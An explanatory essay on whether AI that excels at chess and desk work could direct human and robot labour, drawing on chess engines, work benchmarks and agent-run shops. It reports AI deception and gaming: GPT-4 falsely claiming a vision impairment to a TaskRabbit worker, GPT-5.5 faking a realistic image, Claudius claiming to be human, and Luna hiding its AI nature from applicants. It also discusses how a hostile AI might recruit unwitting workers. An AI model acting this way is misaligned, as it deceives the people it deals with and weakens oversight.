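# Whether AI that outperforms people at chess and cognitive work could direct physical labour

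## The claim and the steps it depends on

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5, according to IBM's company history page *Deep Blue*. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Artificial intelligence (AI) has since moved into programming, mathematics and much other desk work. Some writers infer that machines that outdo people at such work could also get physical work done by directing people and controlling robots. If they are right, lacking a body limits a computer much less than it seems to.

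People made the physical moves for both Deep Blue and AlphaGo. Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* (2007) describes how members of the IBM team took turns sitting across from Kasparov. They watched the board, typed his moves into a terminal and moved the pieces for the computer, which stood in a locked room down the hall. In Seoul, Aja Huang played this role for AlphaGo. A photograph caption in Chouard's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (2016) identifies him as DeepMind's lead programmer. RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo Beat a Go World Champion* describes how a monitor beside Huang displayed AlphaGo's choice and he placed the stone. He also relayed Lee's moves to the program, according to the British Go Association's match report, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016).

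So one party can choose a move and another can make it, and the chooser need not be in the room. Physical work offers examples of the reverse, in which a person chooses and a machine acts. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have built underwater structures and performed surgery in much the same way. In teleoperation, as engineers call this, a person controls a robot from a distance. Binder concludes that a machine under competent control can do skilled physical work. That seems right, though in all of these cases the control came from a person.

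The board games are weak evidence about anything harder, because the operators' job was easy. They were willing, since their employers wanted the machine to win, and they had all the skill the work required. Each instruction was a single move with a single meaning, and placing a piece a few millimetres off centre made no difference, whereas the same error with a drill may ruin the job. Nothing about the board was hidden either. The operator could enter everything that had changed into Deep Blue by typing a few characters, and Kasparov would have pointed out a piece on the wrong square.

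### What directing consists of

Directing physical labour involves six jobs: deciding what physical work should happen, getting people or machines to do it, instructing them, observing the work, checking the result and correcting it. Deep Blue decided which chess moves to make. IBM obtained the labour, the rules of chess made each instruction complete, and people did the observing, checking and correcting.

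Ordinary work is harder to direct than a game of chess. For example, someone might ask an AI agent to get a shelf put up on a wall in another city. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, which can write messages and plans) that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Here the tools might be email, a web browser and a way to pay.

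Suppose the agent hires a person to put up a shelf. To decide what should be done, the agent needs facts that nobody has written down, such as whether the wall is brick or plasterboard, where the pipes run, and how much the shelf will carry. It has to get these from photographs or by asking whoever has the key. Then it must find someone who does this sort of work, agree a price and a day, and arrange for them to be let in. The instruction itself can be short. "Left of the window, 1.4 metres up, for about 20 kilos of books" is enough for a competent handyman, who already knows how hard to lean on a drill and what it feels like when the bit breaks through into a hollow. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that the handyman has it but cannot fully put it into words.

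The agent is weak at observing the work because it sees only what the handyman chooses to photograph. A photo can show that the shelf is level, but hardly whether the screws grip. To check the screws, the agent has to ask for a test, perhaps a second photo the next morning with books on the shelf, and then trust what the handyman sends. To correct a bad job, it has to persuade the handyman to return, withhold payment, or pay someone else to start again.

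If a robot puts up the same shelf, deciding is unchanged. Nobody has to agree to do the drilling, but there has to be a robot in the room with a charged battery and a drill it can hold, and a person may well have had to carry the robot in. Instructing splits into two very different tasks. *High-level planning* is choosing which actions to take and in what order: mark the holes, drill them, push in the plugs, screw on the brackets, lay the board on top. *Low-level control* is producing, many times a second, the forces and joint movements that carry out one of those actions. It works through *actuators*, devices that turn a command into physical movement, such as the motors in the robot's arm. Somebody has to train or program the robot to do what the handyman knew how to do without thinking.

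In return, the agent can observe far more. Cameras and force sensors can provide data throughout the job, and the robot can tug on the finished shelf and measure whether it moves. The agent can correct the drill while it is still drifting, though a misplaced hole remains whether a robot or a person drilled it.

When an AI hires a handyman, most of the difficulty lies in finding him, trusting him and learning what he did, whereas with a robot it lies in the movements themselves. A system could be very good at one and hopeless at the other, so a successful trial with hired workers is weak evidence that it could control a robot.

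### The six steps

Written out in full, the inference from chess to a workforce goes like this:

1. Machines surpass people at a narrow task.
2. Machines surpass people at cognitive work in general.
3. Such machines can get people to do physical work.
4. They can control robots.
5. They can do both on a scale that matters economically or militarily.
6. They could do so against people's wishes.

The debate on catastrophic risk depends partly on this list. Many people fear a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with what people want, and the common reply is that a program without a body cannot do much. Cold Takes' blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes AI systems have hostile goals and answers that they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment from a distance, and earn money. Each of these is a claim about directing labour or paying for it.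 If the claims are true, lacking a body is not much of a safeguard. If they are false, a hostile system can still lie, steal and break into computers, but it cannot build or repair anything, including its own servers. The question also matters to people who don't expect hostile machines. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, as Binder notes, but rulers with a fully automated economy would not need them for either role.

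Not every step in the list depends on the one before it. AI could direct either people or robots to do physical work, and one might work where the other fails. Some harms also need little labour. The work of a handful of people making one dangerous pathogen, for example, would not show up in any economic statistic. Still, success at one step does not guarantee success at the next, and the reasons differ enough to discuss each step separately.

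**From a narrow task to cognitive work.** A narrow AI is a system built for one task. In chess the test is easy to state (beat the best person alive under tournament rules), and machines have passed it, but that is little evidence that they can do anything else. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu, who led the Deep Blue project, imagined the attacks of 11 September 2001 striking the World Trade Center during a match there. Kasparov and the IBM team would have run, and "Deep Blue would just sit there … computing." Kasparov had once taken the opposite view of what chess skill implied. Hoekenga quotes him as saying, after he beat one of Deep Blue's predecessors in 1989, that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books and write the best plays. He therefore thought no computer would ever beat him. Deep Blue did so eight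 years later, although it could not read a book. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, judged that the feat "pales in comparison" to the real-world problems AI researchers were trying to solve, and recalled television comedians joking that Deep Blue could not jump over a fence.

The usual yardstick for success at cognitive work in general is a remote-work-capable AI, a hypothetical system that can do any job a person can do through a computer, at a competitive cost. Cold Takes uses almost the same definition, without the condition about cost. Binder includes the cost and adds a practical test, which is whether you could give the system a task as you would give it to a skilled employee or contractor and expect competent work back. This is a higher bar than any exam, because the system has to complete tasks that employers choose and developers did not prepare for. Surpassing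 people would be harder still, since the definition only requires matching them. Binder, who had tried and failed to automate his own job, did not think in August 2026 that existing systems were close.

A machine could do every office job well and still fail to get people to put up a shelf. People can refuse, take the money without doing the work, or falsely report that all is well. A law could forbid them to take orders from software. Someone with no training may also be unable to carry out good instructions. A fair trial would give the system a goal, a budget and a supply of strangers, with no help from engineers, and have an independent inspector judge the finished work. It should also include a human manager who works only through a screen, because some jobs go wrong at a distance no matter who is in charge. The trial should report how skilled the workers were at the start, since guiding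 a novice through wiring is much harder than booking an electrician.

Binder thinks the step from cognitive work to controlling robots is short. He argues that an AI able to do all remote work would have to master real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning, since jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require them. A system with those skills could run machinery "if given actuators to work with." He adds that language models are already increasingly used for the high-level control of robots, and that systems trained on recordings of people teleoperating machines can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

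His examples are weaker evidence than he suggests. An animator can spend a day on a few seconds of film and redo whatever looks wrong, but a robot can't undo dropping a glass. A better argument is that teleoperating a robot is itself a job that people do through a computer. A system that can do *every* remote job can therefore do that one, so its ability to control robots follows from the definition, at least for robots that a person could steer well enough to do the work.

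This defence changes what evidence the argument needs. If "every remote job" includes steering a robot arm, then proofs and computer programs, however brilliant, cannot show that a system has reached the standard, and someone has to observe it steering the arm. If the phrase excludes such jobs, proofs and programs come closer to being the right evidence, but the conclusion about robots no longer follows. An argument that uses the broad meaning to reach robots and the narrow one to claim that machines are nearly there is using the same phrase in two senses. Planning could also improve much faster than movement, since machines have become skilled at chess more easily than at handling objects.

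Success would be a robot that finishes a job in a room it has never been in, without anyone steering it remotely or fixing its failures, and does so reliably and cheaply enough to compete with a tradesperson. A single good video would not show this, because the robot may have failed many times before the recording, or a person may have been controlling it.

**From single jobs to a scale that matters.** An AI system that can direct the building of one shelf may still be unable to run a construction industry. Robots might work well but each need a technician standing by, or cost more than the people they replace, or depend on parts that factories cannot make quickly. AI-directed human labour (physical work by people whose actions an AI system plans and guides) is limited by the number of people available. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly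 every year, but the calculation assumes machines that can already replace the workers, so it is not evidence that they will. Evidence of this step would be the output of factories, mines and building sites growing much faster than the number of people who work in them. The military equivalent would be a force that machines build, supply and repair as well as operate.

**From ability to defiance.** Everything so far could hold even if people could stop the work whenever they liked. An AI system would depend on robots that have owners, servers that need electricity and payments that pass through banks, so one that can build a power station with permission may be unable to build a garden shed without it. But the person who objects may not be the worker. A handyman who thinks he has an ordinary client may willingly do work that the system's owner or the police would object to if they knew about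 it.

Complete success at this last step would be the catastrophe itself, so researchers can only run smaller tests. Partway through a trial, they could have the owner withdraw permission, block the system's payments, or tell the workers who has been giving the orders, and then see whether the work continues. A handyman who learns all this and keeps working would be evidence for the claim. If he stops, researchers would next need to find out how easily the system can hire someone else who hasn't been told.

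## From chess to general cognitive work

### How a chess program wins

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. It lists the legal moves in the current position, the possible replies to each, the answers to those replies and so on, which produces a tree of possible games. With about thirty legal moves at each turn, two moves by each side give 30 × 30 × 30 × 30, or 810,000, sequences. No computer can follow every sequence to checkmate, so the program stops at some depth and applies an *evaluation function*, a formula that scores the position. A crude one counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and subtracts points for an exposed king.

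The program then works backwards from the scores. Suppose White can either safely capture a pawn or set a trap that will win Black's queen if Black overlooks it but lose White a rook if Black sees it. The program takes the pawn because it assumes Black will make the best available reply. This assumption also saves a great deal of computation, because once the program finds the reply that refutes the trap, it can skip Black's other replies. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta search.

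DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to score positions by playing against itself. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started with no knowledge of chess except the rules. Its neural network takes in a position and produces two outputs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes this as (v, π) = f(s; θ), where s is the position and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The value v is the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and π gives each possible move a probability. The program uses the probabilities to concentrate its search on promising moves, and the value to evaluate a position without playing on to the end.

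At first neither output is useful. But a search that looks several moves ahead picks better moves than the network alone, and every finished game has a known result. After each batch of games, the training procedure adjusts θ so that π moves towards the moves the search selected and v towards the games' results. The improved network then guides the next search. AlphaZero played about 44 million games in roughly nine hours of training, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). AlphaZero then won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

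This method works because the program can see the whole board, the rules are exact, the computer can simulate a game perfectly with very little computation, and every game has a clear result. A workshop that makes oak tables meets these conditions much less well. The manager can't see how damp the middle of a plank is, how blunt the saw has become, or whether the best joiner is about to resign. The work follows some rules, such as how many hours glue needs to set, but they vary with the weather, and a customer can change the order halfway through.

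The lack of an accurate simulator is the biggest obstacle. A workshop that finished one table a day would need about 120,000 years to make as many tables as AlphaZero played games. A computer can simulate a workshop, but only as well as somebody has described it, and a program that practises in the simulation will also learn from the mistakes in the description. The result is also unclear. A customer may be delighted with a table on delivery day and find two winters later that a joint has opened. By then the manager has made hundreds of other decisions, and it is hard to know which one caused the fault.

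Some workshop tasks resemble chess. Fitting the parts of a cupboard onto as few sheets of plywood as possible has exact rules and a countable result, and a computer can try millions of layouts at almost no cost. Software can be superhuman at this task without having any data on whether the plywood is wet.

### The first-step fallacy

Seeing Deep Blue as progress towards a machine that could run the workshop is an example of what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) recounts his objection to the assumption that any improvement in any program is a step towards true AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards a moon landing. Hubert Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle was common sense, which a new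 joiner relies on to keep finished table tops out of the rain without being told.

Mitchell lists this as the first of four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. The second, contrary to Moravec's paradox, is to judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard people find it. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains, but the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades would be much harder for a computer.

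Her third fallacy is being misled by the names researchers give to what machines do. Researchers call a test "reading comprehension", a machine outscores people on it, and newspapers report that computers read better than we do, although the test covers only a small part of reading and the machine may have exploited statistical shortcuts. The word "planning" can mislead in the same way. A chess program plans by searching a tree of legal moves, while a site manager plans by ringing the timber yard, guessing which of two promised delivery dates to believe, and finding the plasterers other work until the wood comes. We can therefore infer little about how well a machine would plan building work from how well it plans chess moves.

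The fourth fallacy is that intelligence is entirely in the brain. Mitchell cites research suggesting that human thought draws on the body and the emotions, and she doubts that anyone can separate thought from either. This is her weakest point against the inference from chess to general cognitive work, because a machine might reach the same competence in a different way, as chess programs did.

Her argument against the first step is convincing about Deep Blue, which nobody turned into a general assistant, but we can't use it to predict which first steps will lead to further progress. One of her examples of overselling, a description of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence", has held up rather well, because GPT-3's successors write software and complete some paid design work. She also listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest things for machines, but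 five years later they do it constantly.

### How much better planning is worth

A machine that could plan in the real world as well as AlphaZero does on a board might still gain less than the chess analogy suggests. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), begin by distinguishing two kinds of work. An architect or engineer produces something, such as a bridge design, that others can judge when it is finished. The head of a company sets a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until years later. AI that does the first kind of work is a tool that people will use. The contest that matters is therefore between a machine with long-term goals and people who have excellent AI engineers and advisers, whereas Kasparov faced Deep Blue alone.

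Barak and Edelman then argue that long-range planning has diminishing returns. Companies and countries contain many people reacting to one another, and small unknowns grow until prediction fails. Beyond that point, a brilliant forecaster does no better than someone using a rule of thumb. A chess engine can sacrifice its queen for an advantage many moves later because the pieces do only what the rules allow, but a board of directors would have to accept such a sacrifice on trust. As evidence that intelligence helps less in leadership than in some other work, they cite Swedish army test scores. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average and doctors about 1.2, although the company heads earned three times as much.

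In replies under the essay, one reader pointed out that the Swedish figures would look like this even if intelligence helped at every level, because companies also select for other traits, and each extra requirement lowers the average intelligence score. Another objected to the appeal to chaos, arguing that wealth and technology have kept growing for a very long time, so a planner who accumulates them can profit without predicting details. One of the two authors answered that simple rules already capture such trends and the rest is noise.

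Barak and Edelman also doubted that intelligence helps much with manipulation, since clever adults fail to talk dogs out of bones. A reader replied that a person who offers something better gets the bone far more often than another dog would. Others noted that a hostile system could avoid long plans and rely on short tasks it does well, such as hacking, and that AI tools that often misread what people want would be little help to them.

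The reply about short tasks matters most for physical labour. Getting a shelf put up takes an afternoon, and a workshop manager sees the results of most decisions within weeks. Chaos over years does not stop a machine from directing such work well, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at work that people can check when it's done. Their argument bears instead on whether an AI could defy people. If they are right, a system that tried to do so would face opponents who also had very good tools.

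Those opponents would also begin with far more resources. Chess players can study that imbalance by having the stronger player give "odds", which means starting without some pieces. The blogger titotal tested how large a handicap would let an amateur beat Stockfish 14 in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. Players measure strength in Elo ratings, and the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), where D is the difference between the ratings. He estimated his own rating at 1,100 and Stockfish's at 3,549, which gives him about one chance in 1.3 million without a handicap.

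He played Stockfish at the highest level available on the website Lichess. When it started without its queen, he lost only one game in ten. Without two bishops, it won about half the games. Without a rook, it beat him some twenty times before he managed a draw, and he needed about thirty more games to win one. He also played a few games in which it lacked only a knight, and lost them all. He tried to avoid large blunders and exchange pieces whenever he could. With the queen missing, he began with 39 points of material against 30. Exchanging all the knights and bishops would leave him with 27 against 18, a much larger advantage in proportion, and the engine would have little left to set traps with. The extra rook helped less because it sits in a corner until late in the game, by which time Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

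A large enough material advantage can beat a large advantage in skill, even in a game of pure skill. titotal used this to refute the claim that a superintelligent opponent would obviously win from any starting position. But the size of the handicap he needed depends on the engine, and Stockfish is poorly suited to playing a weaker opponent from a material disadvantage. It assumes the opponent will find the best reply, so it rarely sets a trap that a grandmaster would see but titotal would miss.

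Developers of another engine, Leela, have since trained versions of it specifically for handicap games. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares facing one to "playing chess while tired". Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook against players rated from 1,900 to 2,463, all far stronger than titotal. The players competed for prize money and had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports another challenge, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponents started without a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes a side plus a second a move, and only one of them, the elite grandmaster Jeffery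 Xiong, finished ahead of Leela, by 20 to 14.

These results show how much it can help to prepare for a particular kind of opponent and to have more time to think. By Leela Chess Zero's estimate, strong players facing an engine that starts without a rook perform about 600 Elo points better in slow games than in blitz. An AI system in conflict with its owners could not rehearse that conflict thousands of times, as an engine can rehearse a game, but it might well act faster than they could think.

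No version of the experiment shows how many soldiers or factories equal a queen. titotal acknowledges this, and adds that the real world offers secrets, new technology and betrayal, which all favour the cleverer side, but that a rogue system might depend on its enemies for electricity. Chess also leaves out the problem of labour, since neither side can recruit or build new pieces and the pieces always move as directed.

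### Why the argument now rests on general models

Writers who expect AI to direct workers and robots now mean general models rather than chess engines. These are mainly language models that have also been trained on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Such a model can be useful in a workshop without first practising in 44 million simulated ones, because it can apply what joiners have written about blunt saws and damp oak, even to a request its developers never anticipated. The contrast between chess and workshops is therefore weaker evidence against general models than against AlphaZero, but it does explain why general models have advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer.

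These general models play chess much worse than specialised engines do, so chess skill and general ability must be different things. The specialised engine Stockfish has passed a rating of 3,700, according to the news site Chessdom. When Google launched Game Arena, a platform on which AI models play games against each other, it conceded in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that specialised engines would beat every leading general model "without a doubt". *LLM CHESS* (2025) compared models' chess results with their scores on mathematics and programming tests. Its best model reached only 758 on a scale based on the website chess.com, about the level of an average online player. In *ChessArena* (2025), a small engine called Maia-1100, which imitates amateurs, ranked above every general model. Some of the models struggled even to make legal moves. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking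 proposed an illegal move 8.7 per cent of the time, or 0.3 per cent when the researchers gave it a list of the legal ones.

Newer models play better. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about even over twenty games against a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2,200, roughly master level. However, Gemini chose from a list of candidate moves and did not have to find them itself. In the same study, several other models did about as badly as random play against a version limited to 1,320. These ratings come from different scales, so comparisons are approximate, but no plausible conversion would bring a general model close to a full-strength engine.

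Language models can play chess well when they are trained for it. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a version of Meta's Llama model that was trained on chess and reached an estimated rating of 2,630, which is grandmaster level. Other models play worse because they have had less of the right training. A general model's weak chess is therefore no evidence that it can't do office work. But a model may be brilliant at mathematics and still poor at another task until someone trains it for that task, and managing physical labour on a building site could be one such task.

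### Evidence from real work

Direct tests of cognitive work are more useful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50 per cent horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and a correction to its method in March lowered recent estimates by up to a fifth.

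A 50 per cent horizon is also a low standard for anyone giving orders. An agent that succeeds half the time at each of ten steps, with nobody checking its work, completes all ten about once in a thousand attempts. Checking and retrying can help it succeed when a failed step wastes only computer time, but a mistake in physical work can waste materials that have to be paid for, such as a wrongly cut beam.

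The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work to measure how much paid remote work AI agents can do (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Freelancers supplied 240 real projects, including architectural plans, product designs, animations and data analysis. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

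When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 8.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. These agents had up to 24 hours for each project, a computer with more than thirty professional programs, and a second agent to criticise drafts. The best success rate rose sixfold in under a year, though part of the gain may come from this better equipment. The July results do not cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

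The best agent failed on five projects out of six, which is far from doing every remote job. The standard also includes cost. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full budget each time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's price, even without the cost of checking the work.

Checking the work was also difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would, but it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. It made a misshapen model and used an image generator to fake a realistic picture. Catching this required opening the model, and current agents still use modelling software badly. An agent checking a handyman's work from photographs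 would not have a model to inspect.

Unlike in METR's results, agents on the index were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish some coding and digital art in minutes, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A long time horizon in software is therefore a poor guide to which other jobs a system can do, and a horizon of 16 hours does not show that it could manage a building site for two days.

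Later models do better on work whose outcomes evaluators can verify. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 tasks from 55 branches of industry. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9 per cent of them, the highest score, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6 per cent. These scores cannot be compared with those on the Remote Labor Index because the tasks and the standard for passing are different.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests. They expect higher scores to go with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for even a high score to show that AI could take over a whole profession. The index's designers deliberately left out projects that required physical labour, direct dealings with a client or evaluation over a long period. An agent that hires a handyman has to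 deal with all three. Trials in which AI agents run shops come closer to testing whether it can.

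## Hiring people and managing them over months

Before AI agents ran shops, researchers tested whether a language model could get a stranger to do a small job. In early 2023, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, access to GPT-4 before its release. The job was to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes how the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people offer to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

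The testers did most of the hiring, though people often retell this as the story of an AI that hired a human. One of them suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website, because GPT-4 could not browse the web. The model wrote the messages, including the lie. The test is fair evidence that a model could get past an awkward question, but hardly any evidence that it could find, book and pay somebody. ARC itself judged GPT-4 ineffective at gathering resources without help.

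Two years later, agents could do more of the organising. In the AI Village, a project of the nonprofit AI Digest, several agents each have a computer and work towards a shared goal. In 2025 the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Twenty-three people came to a San Francisco park that June, and a volunteer hosted the event because the agents could not. Many of the guests were presumably curious to see a party that AI systems had organised, and an employer who needs a drain unblocked can't count on such curiosity to attract workers.

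Models have also become very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint that Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released in June 2026, found that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This matters for recruiting, since someone who can be persuaded to donate might also agree to do an errand. But donating takes one decision, while a job requires turning up for months, which gives an employee plenty of time to notice that an AI manager keeps forgetting things.

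### A marketplace for agents

AI agents can hire people with little need to persuade anyone on RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. People register their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent searches the profiles through a software interface, without clicking through web pages. It can book one person directly or post a task at a fixed price and wait for applicants. The person does the job, sends proof such as a photograph, and is paid, sometimes in cryptocurrency. The agent handles all of this in text, and its owner only has to supply the funds.

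In early February the site had about 81,000 registered people and about 80 agents. By December it had 787,000 profiles, but a profile takes only a few minutes to create and doesn't commit anyone to anything. A much better measure would be the number of jobs that agents chose, posted and paid for, and that people did properly.

The site's first weeks were not encouraging on that measure. The journalist Reece Rogers offered himself for hire there in February for *Wired* and earned nothing. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic, but the delivery was publicity for the startup behind the agent. A person had the marketing idea and used the agent to look for someone to carry it out.

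Hundreds of thousands of people will at least consider taking orders from software if it pays them, but far fewer AI agents had work to offer that was worth paying for. A shortage of willing workers therefore does not seem to be the bottleneck.

### Software that already manages people

Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers, was common long before language models could converse. When someone requests a ride through Uber, the company's software finds nearby drivers, estimates their arrival times and offers one of them the trip. The driver has a few seconds to accept. The app then gives directions and tracks the car's position, and the passenger rates the driver out of five. If the driver's average rating falls too low, Uber may close the account, which amounts to dismissal.

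Warehouse software uses a handheld scanner to show workers which item to fetch and where it is. Each scan confirms that the worker has picked up the right item and records the time, so the software can calculate an hourly rate, compare it with a target and flag long gaps between scans. In 2019 Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* that Amazon had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year. A lawyer for the company wrote in a letter that its system generated warnings and dismissals automatically, though Amazon said that supervisors could override them.

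Computers already direct physical labour on an enormous scale. Uber's software directs more than eight million drivers and couriers. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, surveyed managers in six countries and found that 90 per cent of American firms and 40 per cent of Japanese firms used at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. Many of these tools do much less than Uber's.

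Software can manage drivers and warehouse workers without much intelligence because people have made the work resemble a board game. A trip has a start, an end and a price, and a barcode either matches the order or doesn't. People at the company chose the fare formula, the hourly target and the rating at which a driver loses the job before the software gave any instructions. They also decided to have a warehouse and where to put it. A human supervisor still handles unexpected problems, such as a burst pipe. Algorithmic management depends little on skill at mathematics or programming, so its success is poor evidence that being good at cognitive work would enable an AI to direct physical labour. It does show that people will follow a computer's instructions all day when a company they trust to pay them has arranged it.

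### A vending machine run by an agent

An agent that starts with only a budget and a goal has to make the choices that people at Uber and Amazon made in advance. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests whether language models can make them by giving the models small businesses to run. In its best-known early trial, Project Vend, run with Anthropic in 2025, an agent called Claudius sold snacks, merchandise and tungsten cubes from a vending machine in Anthropic's office. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claudius lost money, let employees goad it into steep discounts and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

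Claudius barely had to manage anyone. When it needed physical help, it sent an email and Andon Labs employees came to restock the machine. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling it. Like the IBM staff who moved Deep Blue's pieces, they understood the job and wanted the trial to work.

For the second phase, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, revised the instructions, added tools and gave Claudius other agents as colleagues. Claudius became much better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith, but still had trouble with those who did not. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, which had a similar machine, manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

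Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven of these machines, which had sold more than $14,000 of goods between them. None had made a meaningful profit, although the company's staff intervened regularly. The agents handled small tasks well but planned badly over longer periods and tended to put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One offered customers credits at its happy-hour price, in effect borrowing from them on terrible terms. A customer also asked that agent to include a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message, and it seemed to prioritise raising the scores over making a profit.

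### The shop in San Francisco

Andon Market, which opened in the Cow Hollow district on 1 April 2026, is a much harder test because its agent has employees. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a payment card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and works through email, a phone line, the card and the shop's security cameras (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

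Luna chose the brand, the stock, the prices and the opening hours. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which draws on a Bloomberg report, describes how Luna found contractors and painters on the review site Yelp to decorate the premises, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. This is close to the example of the shelf, and it worked. However, the painters already knew how to paint, and the people from Andon Labs could check the work in person.

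Luna advertised the jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. It did not always tell them that it was an AI. When one applicant remarked that the interviewer's camera was off, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face. It hired three people, paying one $24 an hour and the others $22, and told The New York Times that the difference was due to experience (*What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, 2026). The employees greet customers, restock the shelves and look out for shoplifters. Luna messages them on Slack, a workplace chat program, to assign tasks, arrange shifts and ask for photographs of the shop.

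So Luna could recruit workers, at least with a real company's name and money behind it, but had more trouble scheduling them. SFist (2026) reports that Luna had the shop ready for opening day but had not scheduled anyone to work. It also scheduled too few people for a busy weekend, and changed the plan after a discussion with Andon Labs.

The shop has not made a profit. The New York Times reported that it had lost $13,000 by late April. Press reports about August differ widely. World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元*, relaying the San Francisco Standard, put the loss at $40,000 by mid-August. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, relaying a later New York Times article, described the shop as "down $62,000" after four months.

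Figures from 15 September help reconcile the two loss figures. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, that revenue was about $20,000, and that Andon Labs had to pay Anthropic about $20,000 to use its model. The account had therefore shrunk by just under $40,000, which matches the lower figure. If the model's cost is added to that, the total is close to $60,000, which roughly matches the higher one. Someone may also have misreported a balance that was down *to* $62,000 as a loss of $62,000. The loss would then be $38,000, and all the reports would agree. None of the reports explains how the loss was calculated, so these explanations are guesses, but the shop probably did not lose an extra $22,000 within a few weeks.

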